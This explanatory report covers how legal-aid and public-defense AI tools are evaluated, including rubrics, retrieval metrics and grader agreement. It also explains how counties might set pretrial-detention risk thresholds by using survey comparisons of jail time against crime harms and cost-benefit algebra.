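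The case for a separate pass-or-fail test on procedure gets stronger as the rubric gets longer, because each failure lowers the total score less. If each of the Stanford Lab's 24 criteria were worth one point, an answer that failed only on procedure would fail the separate test but score 96 percent on the rubric. It would still score 82 percent if procedure counted five times as much as each other criterion.

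Such a test needs careful wording. A tenant who hears "5 days" when the limit is 10 will probably file early and be fine, though one who asks on day six may give up. A tenant who hears "30 days" is much more likely to miss the deadline. A group might therefore fail any answer that gives a deadline that is too late and only deduct points for one that is too early.

Teams need thresholds again when they decide whether to release a tool. The intake team wanted the rubric's score to determine who may use the tool and how closely staff must supervise it, which could require several thresholds. Another team, which was building a tool to find legal defects in eviction notices, said that a tool with 70 percent accuracy and mandatory attorney review is safer than one with 95 percent accuracy and no review. That depends on how many mistakes the attorney catches, and a tired volunteer in a courthouse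 hallway may not catch enough. In 100 notices, the first tool would make 30 mistakes and the second 5, so the attorney would have to catch more than 25 of the 30 for the first to be safer.

The staff who will supervise a tool should help write its rubric. The intake team wrote its rubric before showing it to the legal aid group's paralegals, then decided it should have consulted them first. When the paralegals tested the system, they found a broken Spanish-language option, a routing error and a premature rejection that the team's earlier tests had missed.

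### What public defenders want from these tools

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people with experience in public defense, all but one of them current or former defenders. The interviews took place over a year starting in March 2025. Recruitment was hard, partly because the university couldn't pay government employees. The researchers wrote to more than 150 attorneys and got few replies, so people with a particular interest in AI may be overrepresented.

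Sixteen of the seventeen participants wanted help with evidence, such as finding the moment in hours of body-camera video when an officer reads a suspect their rights. The researchers had expected to talk mostly about legal research. Participants saw less use for AI in talking to clients and the least in courtroom work and defense strategy.

Nine called the output of current tools unhelpful or unreliable. One asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial and got a case in which a mistrial had happened earlier but was not the issue. Another had seen tools cite real cases for principles those cases did not contain. Checking only that the cited case exists would miss both kinds of error, so a rubric for legal research needs a separate item for whether the case supports the sentence that cites it.

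The interviews also suggest how long an answer takes to check as a criterion, which the Stanford list lacks. Cheong and colleagues point out that a lawyer might check the citations in a motion in two hours, but checking whether software flagged the right events in 200 hours of video could mean watching much of it. If the software misses a decisive clip, the client may lose a defense, so recall matters here as it does in document review.

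### The New Jersey search tool

In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with New Jersey's public defender office, whose defenders took part in testing from early on. Experienced lawyers from the office first put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google product that writes answers from documents the user supplies. Sixty-six percent of the answers had problems. Some contained invented or wrong references, some missed legal nuances, and others were incomplete or rambling. The office decided against using NotebookLM for answers, though the researchers accept that the technology may change quickly.

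They built a search tool instead. It returns paragraphs from the office's appellate briefs and other documents that the lawyers already trust. A language model writes only short summaries to help lawyers choose what to open. The tool hides these summaries until someone asks for them, and it blocks copying and pasting. Returning existing paragraphs made grading much easier, because a lawyer can mark each one as relevant or not. *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that the tool is running on the state's own computers.

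Defenders tried 194 searches and marked up to five results for each. Precision, the share of marked paragraphs that were relevant, was 66 percent. Because the briefs are confidential, the researchers also made a public test set with 170 of the defenders' queries, 96,032 paragraphs from public documents and 543 paragraphs that the researchers had marked as relevant. The main metric was *Recall@5*, the share of the relevant paragraphs that appear in the top five results. The researchers chose five because the tool shows five results. The best of eight existing search models reached 37 percent.

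Larger models generally did better, but realistic training data helped a smaller one come close. The researchers first had a language model invent a query for each paragraph and trained search models on these queries, which made the search models worse. They then trained the query-writing model on real defender searches and discarded its weaker queries. They also had a language model expand each query by working through the legal issue, the rule, its application and the conclusion. Together, these steps raised one small model's Recall@5 from 27 to 36 percent. Query expansion without the training was less reliable and lowered recall for the larger models.

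Training on two existing legal benchmarks also made the models worse at defenders' searches. One benchmark uses bar exam questions as queries, and the other uses the text before a quotation in a court opinion. Defenders type queries such as "803(c)(27)," the number of an evidence rule, or "are tinted windows legal in New Jersey." One searched for "reverse 404b," which is when the defense uses another person's past acts to clear the client. The models returned only the ordinary 404(b) rule, which prosecutors typically use against defendants. None of the eight other legal datasets that Stammbach and colleagues compared with theirs had real users' queries, and only two had relevant results checked by hand.

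The recall figures have the same weakness as pooling, because software chose the candidates for each query and the researchers read no more than seven. The effect shows in the office's confidential data, where the model that had supplied the tool's first results scored 52 percent, compared with 31 percent on the public set, because defenders had judged the paragraphs it found. The evaluation also did not measure whether defenders wrote better briefs or clients had better outcomes.

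### When graders disagree

An independent annotator with law school experience checked 100 of the New Jersey judgments. Agreement with the researchers was only fair, with a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.36. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each accept 80 percent of answers at random would agree on 68 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. In New Jersey, two thirds of the disagreements arose because the independent annotator accepted slightly relevant paragraphs that the researchers rejected, which a clearer instruction might fix.

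Other disagreements are harder to fix. Hagan and Al Haider report that when two experienced reviewers labeled the same eviction notices in the Stanford course, they disagreed with each other about as much as either disagreed with the model. Some of the tool's apparent errors reflected unsettled law or practice. The team advised measuring agreement between people before building the tool. TREC had avoided this problem by having one lawyer, the Topic Authority, make the final decisions. A public advice tool has no such lawyer, so its evaluators need a panel to settle disputed cases.

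How well graders agree depends a lot on the question. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who checked specific legal issues one at a time reached 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts reached a kappa of only 0.34 when judging how satisfied the parties were, though they agreed much more about the risk of litigation. Rubric questions should therefore be specific where possible, such as "Does the answer give the correct deadline?" rather than "Is the answer helpful?" Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgmentBench* that researchers rarely justify using a rubric instead of asking which of two answers is better. Comparing two answers is simpler for the grader, but the preferred answer may still have the wrong deadline.

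Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models do it. These models can be too lenient or too strict. In the issue-by-issue study, lawyers were the strictest graders, and the models sometimes accepted an incorrect legal concept that was similar to the right one. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the model was too strict. It matched human graders on 88 percent of answers, but rejected 15 percent of the answers they accepted and accepted only 3 percent of those they rejected. The human graders had the official answer, which made the job easier than judging advice to a tenant.

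Human experts are not always better graders than models. In *BriefMe* (2025), a qualified researcher compared ratings of legal arguments by experts and by a model, and judged the model's ratings more reliable. That researcher also co-wrote the paper, so the evidence is weak. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four models graded each answer with the name of the system that wrote it hidden, and the researchers averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but not of a mistake that all four make. A legal aid office that uses a model as a grader should have a lawyer read a random sample of the answers the model passes, much as TREC's reviewers read documents that every team had rejected.

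### Where the clients are

Most of these panels did not include clients. The New Jersey graders were defenders and researchers, and the 17 people Cheong and colleagues interviewed worked for clients but were not speaking on their behalf. Hagan (2024), in *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, sought the views of community members, partly to counterbalance what lawyers and officials say the public wants.

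Clients can't reliably tell whether a deadline is correct, but they can tell whether they understood the answer and could act on it. They also use the tools differently from experts. In Hagan's tests of Bard, an early Google chatbot, people who were new to such tools typed phrases like "Tenant rights" or "Evicted by landlord" and got poor answers. An expert who writes a careful question with all the relevant facts would never see those answers.

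Recruiting clients as testers has limits. Testers often act out an invented problem in a calm room, and Hagan and Al Haider warn that their behavior there doesn't predict what someone will do a few days before a lockout. Even Hagan and Al Haider's calm, educated testers seemed ready to trust the output without checking it. One team had planned an app for tenants who had lost their cases by missing a deadline, but redesigned it for trained staff after deciding that these tenants could not be expected to catch a false citation.

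Some clients never see the tool. Another team's software helps lawyers decide which criminal charges a person can have cleared from their record. If it makes a mistake, the client may learn only months later that the court has rejected the petition, and will have no reason to suspect the software. To catch such mistakes, the legal aid office would have to track what happens to each petition and trace rejections back to the tool's answers.

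## Asking people to weigh the harms of jail and crime

Someone who grades legal advice for a tenant can weigh a wrong deadline against a clumsy phrase fairly easily, because both mistakes affect the tenant. In pretrial detention, one kind of mistake harms a defendant who is jailed needlessly, and the other harms the victim of a crime that detention would have prevented. A county has to express both harms in the same unit to decide how many needless months in jail are worth imposing to prevent one robbery.

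Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, measured the harm of crime in jail time by asking people how long a stay in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a particular crime. Most answers were short, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that courts can almost never justify jailing someone before trial just to prevent crime. A county could copy the method cheaply, but the answers depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked to imagine.

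### The harms on each side

Jail can do lasting harm beyond the loss of freedom. Gold points out in *Jail as Injunction* that defendants can lose their jobs, their housing or custody of their children, and that detention makes them more likely to commit a crime. The Commonwealth Institute (2022) cites an economics article which found that detention lowered defendants' chance of having a job three to four years after the bail hearing by 9.4 percentage points. Guilty pleas are part of the explanation. People in jail have more trouble preparing a defense, and some plead guilty in return for a sentence of time already served, which lets them go home but leaves them with a criminal record.

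| Who bears the harm | Harm from detention | Harm from a crime that detention would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The person directly affected | Lost freedom; violence, illness and humiliation in jail; a lost job or home | Injury, lost property, fear |
| The family | Lost income and care, stress | Lost income and care, stress |
| The neighborhood | Missing parents and workers, fear of arrest | Fear of crime |
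| Taxpayers | The cost of running the jail | The cost of policing and prosecution |

Stevenson and Mayson's survey covers only the top row. They presume that the harms to the detainee and the victim are each much larger than everything else in the comparison.

### Why money distorts the comparison

Economists often convert harms like these into dollars with *contingent valuation*, a survey method that asks people what they would pay to avoid something. Suppose a town has 10,000 households and 300 burglaries a year, and the average household would pay $120 for a 10 percent reduction. Together the households would pay $1.2 million to prevent 30 burglaries, so economists would value each burglary at $40,000.

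If the same households had less money to spare and offered only $60, the estimate would fall to $20,000, even though a burglary would upset them just as much. Estimates of the harm of jail have the same problem. A poor defendant can't offer much to avoid a month in jail, so the estimated harm of that month is low. In UVA Law's *The High Cost of Pretrial Detention*, a podcast interview, Stevenson adds that people are comfortable comparing two large, bad things directly, but their answers in dollars are noisy.

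Using time in jail avoids much of the problem, since everyone has the same number of days in a month. Some of it remains, because a month in jail harms an hourly worker without savings more than someone whose employer would keep the job open.

A partial cost-benefit analysis of bail, based on existing evidence, also found that pretrial detention was causing large social losses, so the case against current practice does not depend on the new unit alone.

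### What the law asks courts to compare

Stevenson and Mayson take existing law as given, without endorsing it. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed the government to hold Anthony Salerno, an alleged gangster, before trial because of the crimes he might commit. The Court treated such detention as regulation, not punishment, and allowed it when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson read this as a cost-benefit test, under which detention must at least avert more harm than it inflicts.

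Their other principle is that courts must count the detainee's harm in full. The argument goes like this:

1. The state may not punish anyone before a conviction.
2. It therefore may not jail defendants on the ground that they deserve it or have forfeited their right to liberty.
3. Counting a defendant's suffering for less because the defendant is probably guilty would bring that forbidden ground back in.
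4. A month in jail must therefore count as much for a defendant as it would for anyone else.

This changes which jail stays count as harms. At its high threshold, the invented tool in the first section flagged 120 defendants, and the police later rearrested 30 of them. The other 90 are false positives in a confusion matrix. If the court had jailed all 120, Stevenson and Mayson would count all 120 stays as harms, because the law presumes the 30 who were rearrested innocent too. That is four stays for each person whose rearrest the court would have prevented, compared with three if only false positives are counted.

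The reading of "outweighs" in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* is a reasonable minimum, though a judge could object that the word calls for careful judgment and that the Court never asked for arithmetic. The law is vague. According to the paper, no statute or court known to its authors ties a numerical probability of crime to a defined period of time. But a court that says the benefits of detention outweigh its costs should still be able to say roughly how large it thinks each is.

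Statistical scores also leave out some evidence of danger, as the facts of *Salerno* show. Danielle Citron, a law professor who had clerked for the trial judge, recalls in the podcast that a white hearse appeared in front of the judge's house, which Citron took as a threat on the judge's life. Risk assessments have no item for such a threat. Stevenson and Mayson accept that the circumstances of a particular case may reveal a danger grave enough to justify detention.

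### How the survey worked

Stevenson and Mayson ran the first version of their survey in 2017 and later named the method *relative harm valuation*. An earlier abstract called it "Rawlsian cost-benefit analysis," after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair principles are those a rational person would choose without knowing their own place in society. The name fit awkwardly because Rawls opposed adding up gains and losses across different people. The survey borrows only his idea of setting aside one's own position, by asking each respondent to imagine being both the detainee and the victim.

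The online survey had three steps:

1. Participants thought about being in jail and listed what would be difficult about it. They then did the same for being the victim of a crime.
2. They chose between two bad options, such as "spending a month in jail or being the victim of a burglary." If someone preferred the month in jail, the next question made the stay longer, for instance a year.
3. They answered an open question about how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime.

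The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious nonsexual assault. Choosing between two options is easier than answering the open question, but it shows only whether a person thinks the crime is worse than one particular jail stay. The open question gives an exact length of jail time, which some people will more or less make up. Researchers can also check the two answers against each other, since someone who would rather be burgled than spend a month in jail should not then equate a burglary with six months in jail.

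The median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days and a serious assault with a month. Carter (2021), in *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention*, a blog post that appeared before the article's publication, gives the spread behind these medians:

| Place in the ranking of answers | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day |
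| 25th percentile | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Median | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month |
| 75th percentile | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 90th percentile | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years |

The medians are the same as in the published article. (In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, an essay that Stevenson and Mayson wrote with two other researchers, the typical respondent equates one day in jail with "a burglary or robbery." The article's three days for robbery is the better figure to use.)

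The opening question may have influenced the answers. Stevenson and Mayson's examples for burglary and robbery offer a choice between the crime and a month in jail. If the assault questions also began with a month, the median answer of a month may partly reflect that starting figure. This can't explain the medians for burglary and robbery, which were far below a month. If the starting figure affected those answers, it probably raised them, which would mean that people dislike jail even more than the table suggests.

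### How much the answers varied

Respondents varied widely around these medians. One in ten thought that an hour or less in jail was as bad as a burglary, while another one in ten would have spent two months or more in jail to avoid a burglary, which is over 1,400 times as long. These answers are far from precise, though Stevenson is probably right that dollar values would have been even noisier.

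At the 90th percentile, people would spend longer in jail to avoid a burglary than to avoid a robbery, even though a robber uses force or threats. Some respondents may especially fear having a stranger in their home, and others may not have been paying attention.

When answers are this spread out, the result depends heavily on how researchers summarize them. Suppose five people gave the five answers in the assault column. Their average would be about ten months in jail per assault, mostly because one person answered 3.5 years. But researchers could also convert each answer into the fraction of an assault that equals one day in jail. Those fractions average about a quarter, which makes an assault equal to only four days in jail, mostly because one person answered "1 day." The median is one month either way, which is a good reason to use it.

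The median is still a majority-rule figure. A quarter of respondents would accept six months or more in jail to avoid a serious assault, and a policy based on the median gives them much less protection than they would choose. Another quarter would accept five days at most, and the same policy would jail them for much longer.

### Whether different groups agreed

Stevenson and Mayson report that the results were very consistent across race, gender and socioeconomic class. This matters because a county would find it hard to defend a threshold that only one group would accept.

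Experience of jail or crime made little difference either. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson report that nearly a third of the sample said they or a loved one had been in jail or prison, and another third said they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. The medians in both groups, and among people with both experiences, were almost identical to the overall medians.

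This is only partly reassuring. "They or a loved one" groups someone who spent a year in jail with someone whose brother once spent a night there. The essay in Inquest overstates these respondents' experience by calling it "personal experience." Groups with similar medians can also differ in spread. If victims of assault gave more very long and more very short answers than other people, their median could still be the same.

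Bambauer and Roth (2021), who independently invented almost the same survey, did find that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack in order to avoid prison. Their aim was to find out when a prison sentence is excessive. In civil cases, American courts presume that punitive damages are too high if they exceed ten times the harm done. To set a similar limit for sentences, Bambauer and Roth asked how much prison time people would endure to avoid various crimes. Their results suggest that courts routinely impose sentences more than ten times as long as people would endure to avoid the crime.

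The two studies asked about different kinds of confinement for different purposes, so one doesn't refute the other. The gender gap raises the question of whether a court should need stronger reasons to jail a woman, if jail is worse for women relative to crime. No survey can answer that, and the four researchers, who raise it in Inquest, leave it open. Most counties would probably want one standard for everybody, and would then have to explain why a real difference in harm should not count.

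### What respondents had to imagine

Most people have never spent a month in jail, and many have never suffered a serious assault. The four researchers accept that people may imagine such events inaccurately or remember their own experiences incompletely. People often overestimate how long a bad event will hurt them, but they could make that mistake about both jail and crime, so it is unclear which way it would bias the results. The listing exercise at the start probably helps because it makes people think about both experiences before comparing them.

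The best reply is that other studies have found similar results. Researchers have used the method to study police stops, arrests, false accusations and involuntary hospitalization, and found that many people would rather be the victim of various crimes than be treated in these ways by the state. These findings make it unlikely that Stevenson and Mayson's result is due to one unusual group of respondents or one badly worded question, though they do not prove that people can imagine jail accurately.

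The survey leaves out murder, rape and domestic violence, the crimes that judges and the public may fear most from a released defendant. Stevenson and Mayson say the method would not work well for these crimes. It makes little sense to ask how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered, because most people would agree to a lifetime. A group could extend the results by assuming, for example, that a murder is 100 times as bad as a serious assault. One murder would then equal 100 months in jail. But the number 100 would be the group's own assumption, and combining it with survey results would make it look more precise than it is.

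This gap matters most in domestic violence cases, where the possible victim is a specific person the defendant knows. So when a defendant has threatened to kill a former partner, a county should not use the median for assault by a stranger.

Respondents also weighed only the harm to themselves. They did not have to consider a neighborhood's fear after a robbery, the children of a detainee or the cost of another jail bed. Stevenson and Mayson expect both jail and crime to harm other people in such ways, and they doubt that including these harms would change the main result much, which is plausible but untested in their study.

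### Whether harm grows evenly with time

To use the medians for stays of other lengths, someone has to decide how harm grows with time. Stevenson says in the podcast that justifying a month in jail would take 30 averted burglaries, 10 averted robberies or one averted serious assault. The figure for assault comes directly from the median answer. The other two are based on the assumption that a month in jail is 30 times as bad as a day.

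The first day in jail may well be worse than the thirtieth. It brings the shock of being locked up, and perhaps a missed shift and a child left waiting at school. If the first day is five times as bad as each later day, a 30-day stay is as bad as 34 later days (5 + 29) and a one-day stay is as bad as 5, so the month is only about seven times as bad as the single day. If a one-day stay is as bad as one burglary, averting about seven burglaries would justify the month, rather than 30.

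The harm could also grow faster than the time spent in jail. An employer may forgive one missed day but not ten, and a tenant who misses a month's rent may lose the apartment. A month in jail would then be more than 30 times as bad as a day, and even 30 averted burglaries would not outweigh it.

Prison Policy Initiative's *Research roundup*, which collects evidence on the harm of even a single day in jail, reports that 62 percent of people whom judges initially detain spend a week or less in jail. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022) found that detention of any length, including less than three days, was associated with a higher likelihood of a new arrest before trial. Detained people were also more likely to be sentenced to jail or prison, and their sentences were longer. These differences may partly reflect which people judges choose to detain. Still, the findings are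 consistent with much of the harm coming early, and they don't support treating a few days in jail as trivial.

The uncertainty affects the comparison with burglary and robbery far more than the comparison with assault, at least for jail stays of about a month. Researchers could resolve much of it by surveying people about several lengths of stay, for example asking whether one month in jail is worse than four separate one-week stays.

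### Whether an accused person's harm counts in full

If the median answer is right, a court that jails ten people for a month each to prevent one serious assault values each detainee's suffering at a tenth of the victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that this kind of discount is the main reason American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day. They suggest several causes of the discount. People may see defendants as criminals who have given up their right to liberty. Defendants are disproportionately poor, Black and brown, while the public tends to picture crime victims as white and wealthy. And people may assume that time in jail before trial will count toward the sentence.

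The last of these is partly true. Every American jurisdiction credits time in pretrial detention against a later sentence, so a month in jail before trial may add little time for someone who is eventually convicted and sentenced to six months. But Ferzan, in *The Trouble with Time Served*, points out that a defendant whose case is dismissed or who is found not guilty gets nothing. The credit also lets the state avoid facing the full harm of detention. A court that discounted this harm for every defendant because of the credit would undercount it most for the people with the strongest claim to be innocent.

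Stevenson and Mayson admit that the strongest argument for a discount is hard to dismiss. Suppose the police arrest a man after he credibly threatens to attack his sister. If one of them must bear a risk, many people would say it should be him, since he created it. Stevenson and Mayson reply that the presumption of innocence forbids this reasoning before a conviction, but they also say that refusing any discount seems unjust in some circumstances, and they do not resolve the conflict.

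A discount based only on the arrest would be very hard to defend, because it would let a police officer's decision reduce the value placed on a person's liberty. A discount based on evidence of a specific threat, which the defendant can challenge at a hearing, is more reasonable. It would apply to far fewer people, and courts would have to state it openly.

Other legal scholars reject the balancing itself. Alschuler (1986), in *Preventative Pretrial Detention and the Failure of Interest-Balancing Approaches to Due Process*, argued that even a very important government interest cannot justify preventive detention without significant proof of past wrongdoing or an inability to control one's behavior. This objection predates the survey by decades but applies to any version of the method. If the risk were high enough, a cost-benefit test would allow the state to jail someone with hardly any evidence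 that they had committed a crime. Alschuler would require such evidence for detention, whereas Stevenson and Mayson keep guilt out of the calculation.

Baughman (2024), in *Taming Dangerousness*, starts from a right to pretrial liberty and argues that liberty and public safety "do not conflict," because neglecting liberty has led to more crime. If detention causes more crime than it prevents, nobody needs to weigh one harm against the other. Detention may have that effect overall, but it can't in every case, because some people would have committed a crime if they had not been in jail. For those cases, courts still need either a way to compare the harms or a rule, like Alschuler's, that makes the comparison irrelevant.

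### Answering as a policy-maker

Stevenson and Mayson asked people whether they would rather spend time in jail or be the victim of a crime. They decided against asking how bad it is to jail George for a month compared with letting someone burgle Maria's home, because they expected people to assume that George had probably done something wrong and to care less about his suffering.

That is sensible if the aim is to measure how bad jail is. But a county choosing a threshold also has to decide what to do about other people, which brings back the considerations that Stevenson and Mayson removed. Some are prejudices about George, but others are legitimate, such as concern for frightened neighbors or a belief that the state has a special duty to protect victims.

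In one survey experiment, researchers asked 575 Americans to choose the cost ratio for a criminal justice risk assessment, meaning how many false positives they would accept for each false negative. The researchers randomly varied the seriousness of the offense and the stage of the criminal process. On the whole, respondents accepted more false positives than false negatives, so they thought it worse to miss a dangerous person than to flag a harmless one. However, they accepted fewer false positives than the cost ratios of existing tools imply. Their answers varied with the seriousness of the offense and with how good they were with numbers.

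This result may be compatible with the strong aversion to jail among Stevenson and Mayson's respondents, though the two seem to conflict, because the right ratio depends on what each error involves. If a false positive means one day in jail and a false negative means a serious assault, the median respondent should accept 30 false positives to avoid one false negative. If a false positive means a month in jail and a false negative means a burglary, the same person should consider one false positive 30 times as bad as one false negative. Both figures assume that the harm of jail grows in proportion to its length. A ratio that people choose without knowing the length of detention or the crime can't be used for either case.

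Policy questions do not always produce harsh answers either. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Americans Back Limiting Pretrial Detention, Expanding Release* (2018) describes a nationally representative survey in which people strongly preferred policies that treat liberty as the norm and detention as the exception. Support for alternatives to jail crossed party lines. Answers to polls on punishment also depend on the question. Support for tough policies has historically been high when pollsters ask about them alone, but prisons rank fairly low when people have to choose between building them and paying for other programs, such as drug treatment and probation.

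People who must consider both sides of a trade-off thus tend to answer differently from people who hear only one side. A county can't learn the public's "true" cost ratio from any of these surveys. First-person questions are better for measuring harm, and policy questions are better for learning which rules people would accept. A county that reports only one kind of answer could get nearly any result it wanted by choosing how to word the questions.

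It can learn more by asking the same people both kinds of question. Suppose a participant says that three days in jail would be as bad for her as being robbed, but that she would jail someone else for 30 days to prevent one robbery. She is acting as if a defendant's day in jail mattered a tenth as much as her own. The facilitator can then ask her why. If she thinks most defendants are guilty anyway, the group can discuss the presumption of innocence. If she is worried about how a robbery affects the whole street, she has identified a harm that the first question left out.

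### What a small local panel could reuse

The four researchers describe the method as fairly cheap and easy to run with ordinary online survey tools, and suggest that advocates and lawyers could use it as well as scholars. They also advise care in reaching the right population, guarding against predictable biases, removing inattentive respondents and treating people respectfully. For a county panel, that could mean the following:

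- **Describe the events concretely.** "Jail" should mean the local jail, with its real conditions and typical lengths of stay. "Assault" should come with an example of the injury.
- **Keep the listing exercise,** but let half the participants begin with jail and half with crime.
- **Vary the opening figure.** Some participants could start with a choice between the crime and a day in jail, and others with a week or a month. If their final answers differ by starting point, the question is influencing them.
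- **Ask about several lengths of stay,** so that nobody has to assume that 30 days are 30 times as bad as one.
- **Collect answers privately before any discussion.** Otherwise a judge who says "a year" at the start may pull everyone else's answer upward.
- **Let people skip questions.** Someone who has survived an assault may not want to convert it into days in jail, and should not have to explain why.

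A small panel can't measure what the community thinks. Suppose 15 randomly chosen residents answer the assault question, and opinions in the county vary as much as in Stevenson and Mayson's survey. The usual 95 percent interval for the county's median would run from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest, or about five days to six months. A courthouse committee is not a random sample, so its figure would be even less reliable.

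The county could use the panel to improve the questions and then survey several hundred residents. It could recruit extra people who have been in jail or been victims of the crimes in question, and report their answers separately. With 100 residents chosen at random, the interval would narrow to roughly the middle fifth of the answers. The panel could then discuss the full range of results, including what to do when a quarter of residents would accept months in jail to avoid an assault and another quarter would accept only a few days.

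## Calculating a threshold and testing whether a tool can meet it

Once a county has measured how bad its residents consider jail compared with crime, it can calculate a threshold with simple algebra. It then has to test whether any tool can identify people whose risk is above that threshold.

### When only errors cost anything

Suppose a defendant's chance of the predicted outcome is r. Flagging this person is a mistake with probability 1 − r, and leaving them unflagged is a mistake with probability r. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

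Flag: (1 − r) × C_FP

Do not flag: r × C_FN

Flagging costs less when:

r > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. If a false negative is three times as bad, an example from *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), the threshold is 1 ÷ 4, or 25 percent. The same formula gives the ratio implied by an existing threshold. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) points out that a threshold of 75 percent implies that a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative, and that the common default of 50 percent implies that they are equally bad, whether or not anyone intended that.

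If a committee considers a missed rearrest ten times as bad as a needless flag, its threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent. If it considers a needless flag ten times as bad, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 percent. A ratio of "ten to one" therefore doesn't determine the threshold unless the committee also says which error is worse.

### When detention harms everyone detained

This formula suits a flag that leads to a text message but not one that leads to jail, because a correct detention also does harm. A man who would have committed a robbery loses his job and his apartment just as an innocent man would. Wheeler writes in the blog post *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, "Whether you think people deserve the harm does not make it go away." The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) finds it plausible that even correct detentions violate the detainee's rights.

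Let D be the harm of the detention and H the harm of the crime, in the same unit. Detaining someone costs D whatever they would have done. Releasing them costs r × H on average. Detention is therefore worthwhile only when:

r > D ÷ H

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive this from a longer formula with a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes. In their example, preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, so the threshold is 50 percent. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) also measures the cost of detention in units of crime prevented. It notes that the relative costs of false positives and false negatives would work equally well, but uses its own measure because it is closer to the trade-off that policymakers face.

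The two formulas agree once C_FN is defined properly. When a court releases someone who then commits a crime, the victim suffers H, but the defendant has been spared D. The net cost of the mistake is H − D. Putting that into the first formula gives D ÷ (D + H − D), which is D ÷ H. People who use the first formula for jail often enter the whole harm of the crime instead, and so set the threshold too low:

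| Harm of the crime | Threshold if C_FN = H | Threshold if C_FN = H − D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the detention | 9% | 10% |
| 3 times | 25% | 33% |
| Twice | 33% | 50% |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| Half | 67% | None |

The error hardly matters when the ratio of harms is ten to one, but it matters a great deal when the two harms are equal. In that case, following the first column would mean detaining someone with a 60 percent risk, which does one unit of harm for certain to avert 0.6 units on average.

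### Finding the threshold on a ROC curve

Many tools don't give a probability that a court could compare with D ÷ H, but an evaluator can still add up the errors at each cutoff. If n_yes people have the outcome and n_no people do not, the total cost is:

n_yes × C_FN × (1 − recall) + n_no × C_FP × false positive rate

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print this formula with n_yes and n_no swapped. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021), a paper on voice recognition, has them in the right places. The invented tool from the first section can be used to check this. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues say the formula counts misclassifications when both costs are 1, and the tool made 475 errors at its low threshold. The correct formula gives 475, while the swapped version gives 275.

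Lowering the threshold slightly raises both recall and the false positive rate. It pays to keep lowering it until the gain from the first no longer covers the loss from the second. At that point, the slope of the ROC curve is:

(n_no × C_FP) ÷ (n_yes × C_FN)

Suppose a missed rearrest is ten times as bad as a needless flag. With 100 people rearrested and 900 not, extending the flag to another band is worthwhile if the slope is above 900 ÷ (100 × 10), or 0.9. Extending it from the high band to the medium band adds 45 points of recall and 40 points of false positive rate, a slope of about 1.13, so the court should include the medium band. Adding the low band gains 25 points of recall for another 50 points of false positive rate, a slope of 0.5, so the court should leave it out. The probability formula gives the same result, because the medium band's 11 percent risk is above the 9 percent threshold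 and the low band's 5 percent is below it.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' slope formula has the same swap. Here it would give 0.011, which would lead the court to flag everybody. Their main point holds despite this error, since every threshold implies some view of the relative costs. For a tool that sends people to jail, C_FN in these formulas should again be H − D.

### The survey answers as thresholds

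In Stevenson and Mayson's survey, the median respondent thought a month in jail was as bad as a serious assault, three days as bad as a robbery, and one day as bad as a burglary. If a court detains someone for a month to prevent a serious assault, D and H are equal, so the threshold is 100 percent. This means the court would have to expect to prevent one assault for each person it detained.

A shorter stay does less harm, so less total risk is needed to justify it. If harm grows evenly with time, detaining someone for two weeks requires a 47 percent chance of a serious assault (14 ÷ 30), which The Appeal's article by Stevenson and Mayson rounds to 50 percent. The risk has to fall within those same two weeks, because detention can't prevent a crime that would have happened after it ended. A shorter stay is therefore no easier to justify, since the required daily risk is the same. For each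 day in jail, the defendant must have about a 3.3 percent chance of committing a serious assault if released, a 33 percent chance of committing a robbery, or a 100 percent chance of committing a burglary.

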